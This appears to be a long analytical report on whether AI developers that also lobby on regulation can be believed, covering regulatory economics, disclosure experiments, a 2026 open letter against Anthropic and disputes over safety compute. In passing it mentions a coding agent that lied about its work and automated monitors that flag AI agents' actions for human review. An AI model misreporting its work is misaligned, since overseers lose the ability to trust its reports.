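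Stigler himself saw that big companies don't get everything they want from politics. When the government rationed oil imports in 1959, the smallest refiners got quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed, and the largest got 3.8%. If a leading AI developer invites regulation, Congress could likewise write rules that favor its smaller rivals.

*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) explains how a company can profit from a rule that it also has to obey. Raising competitors' costs pays off at once, even if they all stay in business, whereas selling at a loss to drive them out is expensive and may not work. The paper's example is a compulsory product standard, which may shut out rivals at almost no cost to the company that wanted it.

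Suppose a new law requires tests that cost every AI developer $100 million a year. That is $1 per subscriber for a company with 100 million subscribers, and $10 for a rival with 10 million. Some small companies raise their prices or leave the market, and the price of a subscription rises by $3 a year. After paying for its tests, the large company makes $2 more per subscriber, or $200 million more a year, while the smaller rival makes $7 less per subscriber.

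The result depends on that $3. If customers would switch to a free model rather than pay more, the price can't rise and the large company loses $100 million. Salop, Scheffman and Schwartz (1984), in *A Bidding Analysis of Special Interest Regulation*, show that in general a company gains from a rule if the market price rises by more than the company's own average cost. If a rule has no plausible way of hurting rivals like this, an observer can set that motive aside. They add that this wouldn't prove the rule was good for the public, and that a rule can enrich its sponsor and still be good for the public.

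A company that lobbies for a regulation often has sincere allies. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Bruce Yandle wrote that when he reviewed proposed regulations for the US government, he was surprised to find some people in industry afraid he would get rid of costly rules. He compared them to bootleggers, who liked laws closing bars on Sundays because they could sell more liquor. Baptists campaigned for the same laws on principle, which gave the public a moral argument for them.

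Someone may still profit from a law that Baptists support, and a law isn't necessarily bad because bootleggers support it. The details on which the two groups disagree are more informative. Presumably, for example, Baptists would also support police raids on illegal stills and bootleggers would oppose them.

In Yandle's story these are two separate groups, but a frontier developer can include both. Some of its researchers may want strict rules because they fear the technology, while some of its investors may want them because rivals would struggle to comply. The company can then argue sincerely for a law that would also be profitable.

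### When a request is evidence

These are reasons for a legislator to discount a company's request, but a known bias can also make advice more valuable. In 1985 the political scientist Randall Calvert modelled how a rational decision maker should use imperfect advice. *When biased advice is a good thing* (Myers, 1998) applied the idea to foreign policy. A leader learns little when a hawkish adviser recommends an attack. If the same adviser warns against one, something is probably wrong with the plan, and a neutral adviser's warning would be weaker evidence of that.

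Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how large these effects are. Suppose a legislator starts out thinking there is a 0.4 probability that strict rules on AI are warranted. In 100 situations that look the same to this legislator, strict rules would be warranted in 40 and unwarranted in 60.

Suppose strict rules are warranted in 40 of 100 cases. A company that always asks for strict rules will ask in all 100, so its request leaves the probability that they are warranted at 0.4.

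Now suppose the company asks for rules with probability 0.9 when they are warranted and 0.1 when they aren't. It asks in 36 of the 40 situations where rules are warranted and in 6 of the 60 where they aren't. Of its 42 requests, 36 are justified, so a request should raise the legislator's belief that rules are warranted to 36/42, or about 0.86.

Finally, suppose the company would also profit from the rules, and so asks for them 0.6 of the time even when they are unwarranted. It still asks in 36 of the 40 cases where they are warranted, but now also in 36 of the 60 where they are not. Only half of its requests are justified, so a request raises the belief that the rules are warranted from 0.4 to only 0.5.

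As a formula, with W for "strict rules are warranted" and A for "the company asks for them":

P(W given A) = P(A given W) × P(W) / [P(A given W) × P(W) + P(A given not W) × P(not W)]

The table adds an invented company that would lose money under strict rules and seldom asks for them.

| The company | Asks when warranted | Asks when unwarranted | Belief if it asks | Belief if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
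| Always asks | 1 | 1 | 0.40 | – |
| Mostly follows the evidence | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.86 | 0.07 |
| Would profit from the rules | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| Would lose from the rules | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.91 | 0.32 |

The company that would lose from the rules is the most convincing of the four when it asks for them, as Calvert's argument predicts. Its usual opposition is only weak evidence against the rules, since it would have objected in most cases anyway.

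A company that always asks for strict rules may be sincere. Its leaders might be so sure that AI is dangerous that they would ask whatever their latest tests found, but then a legislator would learn nothing new from their request. This is awkward for a company whose founders were worried about AI from the start. Legislators can learn more from its changes of position than from its general attitude, so Anthropic's move in 2026 from asking for transparency laws to asking for binding rules should count for more than another speech about risk.

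In practice the legislator won't know which kind of company is asking. If the company is equally likely to be the one that mostly follows the evidence or the one that would profit, the legislator's belief should rise to about 0.63. Learning which it is would raise that figure to 0.86 or lower it to 0.5, so finding out is worth some effort.

One way to judge whether a company means what it says is to look for a costly signal, a statement or act that would be too expensive for someone who didn't mean it. The expected cost of asking for a strict law depends on how much the request raises the law's chance of passing. Suppose a law would cost a company $200 million, and asking for it earns $50 million in goodwill. If the request raises the law's chance of passing by only 5 percentage points, the expected cost is $10 million, and even a company that dislikes the law gains by asking for it. If the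 request raises the chance by 50 points, the expected cost is $100 million, and the company would need some other reason to want the law. Calling for a strict law that has no hope of passing is therefore close to cheap talk.

### Three tests of a lobbying position

What a legislator most needs to estimate is how often the company would ask for the same rule if it weren't warranted. Three questions help:

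1. Does the proposed rule bind the proposer? A rule binds a company if it forces the company to do something it otherwise wouldn't. Many proposals apply to the proposer on paper but require only what it already does, or exempt the models it has already released. Such a rule can still be useful, because it stops the company from abandoning a precaution later, but asking for it costs little.
2. Would the rule cost the proposer more than its rivals? The comparison should be relative to size, since the same bill for testing can be trivial for one developer and ruinous for another. Exempting small companies, as Anthropic's framework does, helps start-ups but not a mid-sized competitor just over the threshold.
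3. Is the private text as strict as the public speech? Speeches earn goodwill from the public, while the wording of a draft determines what the company would have to do. Because offices rely on lobbyists for drafting, a weak clause in a company's text can survive into the bill.

A rule that fails the cost test may still be a good one, because almost any serious testing requirement has fixed costs, which are a heavier burden on small companies. When a rule fails, a legislator should look for evidence from people who wouldn't profit from it, and ask whether the proposer would accept a version that helped rivals comply, for example through publicly funded testing.

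The private-text test is the hardest to apply, because outsiders seldom see the text. They saw Anthropic's draft bill only because it leaked in October 2026. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival federal bill. Anthropic's head of federal affairs replied that the draft left out some things the company would like to see in law. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the company would change the draft.

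If the draft legislation a company gives to legislators is weaker than its speeches, that is some evidence that the speeches overstate what it wants, because a negotiator who expects to be bargained down usually opens with more than they would settle for. But the company may be asking for what it thinks Congress will pass, or some of its ideas may be too new to put into legal language, as Anthropic said of its own. If developers published every draft they gave to legislators, anyone could compare the drafts with the speeches without waiting for a leak.

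A company that passes all three tests probably means what it says, but it could still be wrong about the danger or the law.

### What in-house research adds

Safety research lets a company give legislators evidence that others can check. Navin Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk, in which people can lie without penalty, with models in which they can withhold information but can't lie about it. Reporting a flaw in widely used software is close to the second case, since other experts can reproduce the flaw. Without the developer's research, legislators might not have learned for months that an AI model could find such flaws.

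Withholding a test result helps a company less than it seems, provided that legislators know which tests it has run. Suppose ten developers run the same test, and each wants its model to look safe. The one with the best result publishes it. Legislators then assume that the other nine did worse on average, which gives the developer with the next best result a reason to publish too. This continues until only the worst result is unpublished, and everyone can guess what it was. By the same reasoning, if a developer gains from alarm, its silence suggests that the result was reassuring.

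This fails if outsiders don't know that a test took place, because silence could then mean there was nothing to report. A law that made developers list the tests they had run, even without the results, would make their silence much easier to interpret.

Research also builds a reputation that helps with lobbying. Hall and Deardorff cite the political scientist Jeffrey Berry's work on citizens' groups. Research by these groups tends to get more favourable press coverage than material from corporations because people think it is accurate. A developer with respected safety researchers can have some of that credibility as well as a corporation's lobbying budget.

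The company has a reason to be honest, because it would lose that valuable reputation if legislators caught it misleading them. But the reputation can also lend credibility to proposals that the research doesn't cover, as the Mythos finding did for Dario Amodei's design for a regulator. Suppose a company's lobbyists ask for a licensing law that would hurt its rivals. A legislator who trusted the lobbyists as much as the company's researchers would raise their estimate of the probability that the law was warranted from 0.4 to 0.86. Because the company stands to gain from the law, its request justifies an increase only to 0.5.

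## Experiments, polls and public statements on credibility

The legislator in these examples knew how much to discount claims from a company with a stake in the outcome. Experiments with doctors and students suggest that real people find this hard. Some trust good research less because of who paid for it, and others follow bad advice even after a clear warning about the adviser.

### Who paid for the trial

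*A randomized study of how physicians interpret research funding disclosures* (Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues, NEJM, 2012) tested how much a funder's name matters to doctors. The researchers presented 503 internal medicine specialists with summaries of invented drug trials. The results come from 269 doctors, according to *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012), a post on the journal's blog.

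The doctors read about trials of three made-up drugs, with names such as lampytinib. The researchers randomly made each trial strong, middling or weak by changing features such as its size, length and number of patients who dropped out. They also varied the funding note, which named a drug company, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) or no funder.

The doctors had more confidence in the higher-quality trials and were more willing to prescribe the drugs tested in them. But they trusted a trial less if a drug company had paid for it, and Kesselheim and colleagues found this effect whatever the trial's quality. NIH funding inspired the most confidence, according to NEJM Clinician. If people treat AI research the same way, a developer can gain credibility by using better methods but will still have less than a public body would for identical work.

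The blog post applauded the doctors for their scepticism, while a commentary in the same issue of the journal was titled "Believe the data". Both attitudes can be reasonable. Doctors who have all the data can ignore who funded a trial. Scepticism makes sense when they have only a summary, because they can't see what it leaves out and companies' trials tend to report favourable conclusions more often. Most readers of a developer's safety report likewise see only a summary of the data.

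Other doctors have paid less attention to funding. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, a randomized trial with general practitioners, found no evidence that these disclosures had a large effect on the doctors' confidence. In *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, Dutch psychiatrists judged a trial of a fictitious antipsychotic drug about equally reliable whether or not they read that industry had paid for it. They were more critical when the drug appeared to work.

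One possible reason for the difference is that the American internists knew the study was about funding, which may have prompted them to look for the funder. A doctor skimming a real journal gets no such prompt. The 2012 result alone doesn't show that legislators automatically discount what a developer publishes.

### What a poll on trust measures

The Dutch researchers noted a striking gap between what psychiatrists thought of the drug industry and how little its money affected their judgement of a trial. The same gap could affect polls about AI. Someone who tells a pollster that they don't trust AI companies to be honest about danger may still believe a particular claim from one of them when they read it in the news.

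Who should set the rules is yet another question. A respondent could think that Anthropic understands its models better than any government does and still want the government to regulate them. Another could distrust companies and government equally and prefer academics or nonprofits, without thinking that either has the staff for the job. A low score for companies on one of these questions therefore can't be treated as a low score on the other.

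A poll can measure credibility better if it includes an experiment. Every respondent reads the same safety finding, attributed at random to a developer, a university, a nonprofit or a government institute. The difference in belief between the groups is then due to the source alone.

None of the experiments described here isolates the effect of combining a frontier developer's three roles. In Kesselheim and colleagues' experiment, the drug companies had an interest in the product, but the doctors read nothing about lobbying. To isolate the effect, a researcher would need to vary separately whether the source sells the model and whether it lobbies on the law. Lobbying might reduce a university's credibility too, so combining the roles does extra damage only if lobbying reduces a developer's credibility more than a university's.

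### When disclosure makes advice worse

Disclosure is the mildest remedy for a conflict of interest. It should work if listeners know how to use the information, but Cain, Loewenstein and Moore showed in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005) that it can leave them worse off. Cain describes the experiment in detail in a dissertation of the same name.

The researchers recruited 147 students, made 67 of them advisers and asked the other 80 to estimate the value of six jars of coins. Advisers could examine each jar closely and knew it held between $10 and $30. Estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away and received an adviser's written suggestion. Estimators earned more for accurate estimates.

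In one group, advisers also earned more when the estimate was accurate. In the other two, they earned more when it was too high. This conflict was hidden from estimators in one of these two groups and disclosed in the other, in a note in large bold type under the suggestion. All advisers also gave a private estimate, with a bonus for accuracy, so the researchers could compare what advisers believed with what they advised.

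| Average per jar | Shared interest | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Suggestion minus adviser's private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's final estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

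Advisers exaggerated more than twice as much when estimators knew about the conflict of interest. The researchers suggest that some advisers may have felt less guilty because they thought the estimator had fair warning, and that others may have exaggerated to make up for the distrust they expected.

After the warning, estimators moved about $2.50 further from the advice, but the advice had risen by $4. Warned estimators earned about a fifth less than those who knew nothing of the conflict, and their advisers earned about a quarter more. Both differences in earnings fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance, though the increases in exaggeration and error met it.

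One weakness of the experiment is that students tended to undervalue the jars, so inflated advice sometimes pushed them towards the truth. With disclosure, the average estimate was almost exactly the true average of $18.16, though individual guesses missed by more. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment, in which 261 people estimated the prices of real houses. Each estimator kept the same adviser for four rounds, and conflicted advisers in the disclosure group had to write out the disclosure by hand. This time estimators discounted the advice significantly and in the right direction, but Cain still reports a similar effect on what each side earned.

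Part of the trouble is that people can't easily ignore a number once they have seen it. Cain and Moore asked 112 students questions such as the population of the United States, after suggesting an answer 50% too high or too low. Some students read that the suggestion came from someone who wanted them to answer too high. Their answers still moved toward the suggestions, and none of the study's warnings made a significant difference. Cain also describes a mock trial in which a lawyer asked for damages of either $15 million to $50 million or $50 million to $150 million. The median awards were $15 million and $50 million, even though the judge had told jurors that the lawyers' figures weren't evidence.

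Numbers in a company's draft legislation could work the same way. A congressional office may know that a developer wrote the draft and still start from its thresholds and deadlines. Mowshowitz raised this concern when he objected to Anthropic offering its leaked bill as a "template or anchor".

*Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) reviews several later experiments in which disclosure worked better. Koch and Schmidt found that disclosure reduced bias when listeners learned the true values and advisers had reputations to protect, and Church and Kuang found the same when listeners could punish bad advice. Cain and Banker object that advisers in these experiments knew the answer within such a narrow range that bad advice was plainly a lie. Doctors with ties to drug companies usually believe what they tell patients, so nobody can catch them lying.

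Other experts can check a software flaw that a developer reports. But the developer's judgment that a model is unlikely to escape human control, or that 30 days is long enough to test one, can be badly biased without anyone being able to prove it. Disclosing the conflict of interest should help most with claims that people can already check.

In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy added reputation and competition to the coin-jar experiment. They suggest that compulsory disclosure may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. But a legislator who wants a second opinion on a frontier model has only a few other developers to ask, and most of them also want to sell such models.

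Disclosure can also put pressure on the listener. Cain and Banker describe experiments in which people felt pushed to follow advice after the adviser admitted a conflict of interest, because refusing would look like an accusation of dishonesty. The pressure fell when they could decide in private. Officials who depend on a developer's goodwill for access to its models may feel similar pressure, which is a reason to reach their conclusions without the company present.

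### Arguing against one's own interest

The theory of costly signals predicts that people will believe a speaker who has something to lose. A textbook chapter in Rozenberg Quarterly gives an example from 1966, when Walster, Aronson and colleagues found that a criminal was very persuasive when he argued for stronger law enforcement.

Eagly, Wood and Chaiken worked out in 1978 why this happens. *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (Wood, 1978) describes their experiment. People read about a town whose main employer was polluting a river, then read a speech in which a lawyer running for mayor called for strict measures against the pollution. Some learned that he had worked with environmentalists, others that he had worked with industry. The researchers also varied whether he was speaking to company workers or to environmentalists and businesses that depended on tourism.

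Readers found the speech more persuasive when it was not what they expected from the speaker. When his background explained his position, they discounted the speech because they thought he was sincere but had a biased view of the facts. When he told an audience what it wanted to hear, they discounted it because they thought he was insincere.

People can suspect a frontier developer of both bias and insincerity. A safety researcher who joined Anthropic because he feared AI may seem honest but too ready to see danger, while a lobbyist for the company may seem to be saying whatever helps its business. Proof that the founders are sincere would address only the suspicion about the lobbyist.

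Listeners must also agree on what the speaker's interest is. Someone who thinks talk of danger frightens customers away will hear a developer's warning as going against the developer's interest, like the criminal asking for more police, while someone who thinks alarm is good for business will hear it as an advertisement.

Speakers can't count on an advantage from taking an unexpected position. Wood cites an experiment by Koeske and Crano in which a speaker who argued as expected lost a little credibility but persuaded people just as well as a speaker whose background they didn't know. She also expected the advantage to disappear when listeners strongly disagreed with the message, because they would look for some explanation other than the facts for the speaker's position. A legislator who thinks the idea of AI escaping control is absurd probably won't change their mind because a chief executive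 is worried about it.

Distrust of a source can also fade. In *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, Hovland and Weiss (1951) found that people discounted material from untrustworthy sources when they first read it, but became less sceptical over time as they separated the content from its source. A developer with a poor reputation might therefore still influence what people believe about AI a few months later, whether its message was alarming or reassuring.

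### The MisAnthropic Statement

*The MisAnthropic Statement*, an open letter of three sentences, appeared on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, organized it. The signatories write that Anthropic warns of AI that improves itself and escapes human control, yet is racing to build it first. They accuse the company of using "safety branding" to win over investors, employees and the public while quietly weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for regulation that served its own interests. They conclude that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company" and call on people to reject its pursuit of power.

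In a short introduction, the organizers explain why their letter targets Anthropic and not its rivals, which are also racing. They argue that only Anthropic presents itself as a safety company and uses that reputation for commercial and political ends. They object to the combination of roles itself, because they think the credibility Anthropic earns in research helps it sell models and influence laws.

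*‘Not a safe AI company’: MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reported three charges the organizers made in support of the statement. They said that Anthropic had warned about self-improving AI while presenting it to investors as a core advantage, that in February it had dropped its commitments to pause development even if rivals did not, and that it had lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) called the signatories a "rare coalition".

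The signatories were a mixed group. Max Tegmark and Nate Soares, who lead organizations that warn about AI, signed alongside Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Others included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel Prize-winning economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the law professors Laurence Tribe and Lawrence Lessig, two novelists and a former prime minister of Nepal. "People in this coalition disagree on almost everything," said Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center. Within a week, more than 1,000 people had signed, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

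Agreement among such different people is more impressive because they are unlikely to share one bias, but they may not have agreed on very much. The phrase "self-serving regulation" can cover opposite complaints. Someone who wants AI to move faster could object that the regulation would be too strict, whereas the Center complained that Anthropic had tried to weaken bills.

Some signatures are also stronger evidence than others. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI, a competitor of Anthropic, and now runs another AI company, so his criticism of Anthropic is unsurprising. Criticism from safety researchers is stronger evidence because Nolan reports that Anthropic had long counted them among its closest allies. About a dozen of the signatories on the site are mathematicians or statisticians, whose standing in their field gives them no special knowledge of Anthropic's conduct. Nobody knows how many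 people declined to sign, so the list can't show what share of experts agree with it.

Soares published his own argument the next day in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026). He isn't sure whether Anthropic's bet can be right, but he thinks a company that makes such a bet must also do everything it can to change the circumstances behind the bet.

Other critics distrust Anthropic for nearly the opposite reason. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute thinks it has always worried too much about future catastrophes and too little about the harm today's chatbots do, for example through ordinary errors. She called its reputation a "veneer of safety" used in marketing. If Anthropic did what Khlaaf wants, it might well lose more support among the signatories who fear superintelligence.

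Anthropic defended itself in general terms ten days after the letter, in Nolan's article about the company's break with the safety movement. A spokesperson said the company was trying to start a "race to the top" and show that careful development can also succeed commercially, and that it remained true to its vision. These remarks don't address the three charges, and a critic could accept that Anthropic wanted such a race while doubting that it was still leading one.

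The letter is good evidence that Anthropic has lost the trust of some well-informed people, but it gives no reason to think that the company's research is wrong. The three charges are about what the company is building, what it has promised and what it has asked legislators to do, and none alleges a false finding or a faulty experiment. The letter could still harm the research indirectly, if readers start to discount Anthropic's papers as the doctors in Kesselheim's study discounted trials from drug companies.

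### Warnings that people believed

The letter's first sentence relies on Anthropic's warning that self-improving AI could escape human control. The letter's organizers distrust the company, but they quote the warning as an admission, and it is more useful to them because it came from a developer. So people can believe a warning without trusting the company that issued it.

A company may even gain credibility by disclosing bad news about itself. Cain cites research by Mercer, who found that managers seemed more trustworthy, at least for a while, after they forecast disappointing earnings. Anthropic later relied on its record of candour when Coxon accused it of gambling with people's lives. A spokesperson replied that the company had "always been transparent" about the risks and had some of the industry's strongest safeguards, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as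 AI warning dogs IPO push*.

It is less clear who believed the warnings. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argued in August that they had been effective with engineers, safety researchers, business customers and investors, but could backfire with everyone else. It compared Anthropic with airlines, which stopped using the word "safe" because it made passengers think of crashes. This argument rests on an analogy, not a measurement, and the analogy is imperfect because an airline wants its passengers to feel calm, while a developer that sincerely thinks the public is too calm about AI should count some alarm as a success.

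Believing a warning doesn't always change what people do. Anthropic's prospectus warned investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and they bought more than $81 billion of its shares in the largest stock market listing ever. They may have thought the warning was a formality, or believed it and expected the company to make money anyway.

The effect of Anthropic's announcement on officials is hard to separate from the effect of the technology. By the time US officials discussed Mythos Preview's abilities in 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute had run its own tests of the model, and millions of people could see from their own use how quickly AI was improving. The announcement probably made governments pay attention sooner, but there is no way to test that.

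If a developer wants the public to believe its warnings, it should give them where they could do the most harm to its own interests. Soares says that a television interviewer asked Dario Amodei in September whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans, and that Amodei changed the subject, then suggested that the chance of things going wrong was not very high. Soares is a critic and chose the example to make a point. But a plain "yes" to a large audience, two months before the company sold its shares, would have been more convincing than the same warning in a prospectus.

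## Company records: how safety work competes for compute, staff and time

A developer can regularly warn about AI in public and still give its safety researchers too few resources. The multitask model predicts this, because effort shifts towards work that a company can measure and reward. One can check by looking at how a company divides its compute, staff and time. Companies keep most of these decisions private, but much is now known about one of them at OpenAI.

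### OpenAI's Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, led the team. OpenAI pledged it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over four years.

The team lasted ten months. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI folded what was left of the team into its wider research, as Goldman (2024) reported. A few days later, half a dozen people who knew how the team had worked told Fortune (2024) that it never got its 20%, and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly refused its requests for chips even though its budget was far below that level. Bob McGrew, a vice president of research, relayed the refusals, according to Quartz. A much later investigation by *The New Yorker* put the team's share at 1–2%,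 according to a summary in daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*.

In a post that OODA Loop quoted, Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities "for quite some time" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". As he left, he also told his colleagues he believed they could change the culture.

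OpenAI told US senators in a letter that summer that the pledge had always been for safety work across the company over several years, not for one team. If so, the team's complaint doesn't prove that OpenAI broke its promise, because computing power used by other safety teams would count too. OpenAI could settle the matter by publishing the total used for safety work.

The pledge was vague in other ways. One person told Fortune that OpenAI never made clear whether it meant 20% each year for four years or 5% a year. And "secured to date" tied the promise to the computing power OpenAI had in mid-2023. Suppose it had 100 units then and promised safety 20 of them, at 5 a year. Suppose it also used 100 units in the first year and tripled its use every year after that. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Josh You of the research group Epoch AI, estimates that OpenAI's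 spending on compute has grown at roughly that rate. Safety's share would fall from 5% in the first year to 1.7% in the second and 0.2% in the fourth. OpenAI could keep its promise and still use only 0.5% of its computing power over the four years on safety.

Most of the witnesses were anonymous, and some probably had a grievance. But several made the same specific claim, which OpenAI could have refuted by publishing a number. That makes it the best evidence so far that a frontier developer gave its own safety research too few resources. It is weaker evidence against one company building frontier AI, researching its safety and lobbying on its regulation, because Leike now leads safety research at Anthropic, which also does all three.

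### What became of OpenAI's later teams

Fortune (2024) listed eight more safety researchers who had left OpenAI by August 2024, including John Schulman, a co-founder. In October the company closed its AGI Readiness team, which had advised on whether OpenAI and the world were prepared for human-level AI, and the team's leader, Miles Brundage, left. OpenAI had formed a Mission Alignment team in September 2024, but disbanded it in February 2026 and moved its members to other jobs. The July 2026 reorganization put the remaining safety teams under a vice president who also runs research.

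When OpenAI spreads a safety team's researchers across the company, outsiders lose the record of what resources safety work receives. Because Superalignment was a team with a budget and a public promise attached to it, reporters could ask whether it got its 20% of compute. They have no similar way to check safety work that many groups do part-time. OpenAI can fairly say that the people matter more than the organization chart, and that researchers spread through the company may have more influence than a separate team.

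### Safety's share in 2026

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, gives the most specific figure now available. Between 13 and 20 July, safety work took about 6% of the computing power that the company used for AI research and development. The paper proposes tracking where computing power goes, how much AI research is done by AI, and how well a company oversees its AI agents.

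Two news outlets have explained Anthropic's second figure, 12%, in incompatible ways. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, it is safety's share of the research that AI carries out. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), it is the share of all research computing that went to AI-driven research, whether on safety or anything else. Only IT之家's reading makes the figure a measure of safety work, and it would mean that safety gets a larger share of AI-driven research than of Anthropic's research overall.

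IT之家 reported that Anthropic considers the 6% figure conservative because it excludes work that improves both safety and capability, as well as the computing power used to run filters called safety classifiers. The company added that safety research usually needs less computing power than training a frontier model, so a low share of chips doesn't mean a low share of effort. These points are reasonable, but the figure covers only one week, which the company chose. Anthropic describes the measurements as a prototype that still needs independent checks and a common method before anyone can compare companies.

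A small share of a huge budget can still be a lot of money. One estimate (You) is that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. If half of the quarter's spending went on research and development, which is only a guess, a 6% share of that half for safety research would be about $300 million, more than two-thirds of what the whole company spent on computing and infrastructure in 2023. Whether that is enough depends on how fast the danger has grown since then, which budget figures don't show.

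There seems to be no comparable figure for Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, and OpenAI has published nothing similar to Anthropic's breakdown. The number of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees who work on safety isn't public either.

One of its other measurements does give some indication of how scarce human attention is. Each week, automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of what Anthropic's AI agents have done and pass about 50 of them, or one in 2,000, to a person. The monitors may choose those 50 very well, but if they don't, the number of staff available to read the rest limits how much anyone will find out.

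Anthropic's prospectus doesn't seem to include a safety budget, although a company selling shares has to describe its business in detail. Mowshowitz's close reading of the filing, *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), covers the company's revenue, cash and commitments to buy computing power, but safety spending is not among his ten main findings. American accounting rules require companies to report their total spending on research and development, but not how much of it went to safety.

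### How the definition changes the percentage

Even a company that wanted to report honestly what share of its compute, staff and time goes to safety would have to decide what counts as safety work. There is an old dispute over whether reinforcement learning from human feedback counts, and the same question applies to much of the company's other work. For example, a tool for finding out why a coding agent lied about its work helps both safety staff and the people who have to fix the product.

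A hypothetical developer uses 2,000 units of computing power. Half goes to research and development: 60 units for work solely on safety, 140 for work that serves both safety and the product, and 800 for making models more capable, including 600 for one big training run. The other half goes to serving customers, including 100 units for running safety classifiers.

| What counts as safety | Out of what | Share |
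|---|---|---|
| Safety-only research (60) | All computing power (2,000) | 3% |
| Safety-only research (60) | Research and development (1,000) | 6% |
| Safety-only research (60) | Research and development without the big training run (400) | 15% |
| Safety-only and dual-purpose research (200) | Research and development (1,000) | 20% |
| The same, plus classifiers (300) | Research and development plus classifiers (1,100) | 27% |

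In this example, a critic can truthfully report 3% and a press officer 27% for the same allocation of chips. A company could also raise its safety share just by classifying more of its existing training as dual-purpose.

The trend under a fixed definition is therefore more useful than any single figure. Anthropic's 6% will become informative once there is a second measurement made in the same way. If the figure falls while the company warns that danger is rising, the drop will be hard to explain away.

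Outside auditors could keep the definition fixed. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log every job that runs on its chips, with the hours used, the user and the purpose, and that the logs be used for a public disclosure. They want to verify a slowdown, so they separate capabilities research from everything else. In their example, capabilities research falls from 66% of computing power to 20%. They argue that with extra safeguards an audit could keep its error to about 6% even if the company were trying to cheat. That would be accurate enough to detect such a fall, but if they mean six percentage points, it would be too imprecise to check a safety share of 6%.

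### What the listing did to incentives

Anthropic's stock market listing on 19 November 2026 raised $81.3 billion, and a private share sale raised another $26 billion, according to NPR. Each of the seven co-founders holds a stake worth more than $20 billion. Employees hold an estimated $232 billion, or about $44 million each. If that total includes the founders' stakes, the average for everyone else is at most about $17 million.

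Staff other than the founders could sell up to a tenth of their shares on the first day, so most of their wealth still depends on the share price. If a delayed launch cut the share price by 10%, the average employee would lose between $1.7 million and $4.4 million on paper. Even an engineer who isn't greedy could notice that potential loss when deciding whether a worrying test result needs another month of work.

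The legal scholar Roberto Tallarita told NPR he worries about decisions such as whether to hold back a very advanced model for a couple of months of extra tests. He said founders and employees could join forces against the Long-Term Benefit Trust if it wanted the delay. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, expects sudden wealth to make people's egos larger and the stakes feel higher.

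Outside shareholders have less power at Anthropic than at most listed companies. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) describes a special share that gives the founders 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and the company's legal form requires it to weigh the public benefit alongside investors' financial interests. So investors can't simply vote for faster launches. The share price could affect decisions only through the founders' and employees' own wealth, or through Anthropic's need to recruit staff and raise money.

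Mowshowitz found that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand in October and commitments of roughly $800 billion for computing power. The cash would carry it through a delay of a few months, but the commitments make a delay of a few years almost unthinkable unless its suppliers agreed to wait. He also thought that the filing played down how much the company would pay for safety.

Experts say Anthropic has wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic IPO tests AI safety promises as profits loom*). That leeway would protect directors who spent less on safety as much as those who spent more than investors liked.

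NPR reported that at the listing, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would not hurry the training or release of its models and would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident of their safety. There is no reason to doubt his sincerity, but the promise sets no threshold, and Amodei himself decides when confidence is high enough. Outsiders could tell whether he had kept it only if they learned that safety staff had wanted to delay a launch, and what happened next.

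Developers were also racing before the public could buy their shares, so the stock market does not explain all of the pressure on safety work. OpenAI had postponed its own listing when Sam Altman, in the same week, described the rivalry among developers as a "race dynamic in the fog of war" and called it a bad thing.

### What resignations can show

When Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026, his announcement on X drew over 115 million views within days, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He left two months before any of his equity would have vested, and told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation of Anthropic.

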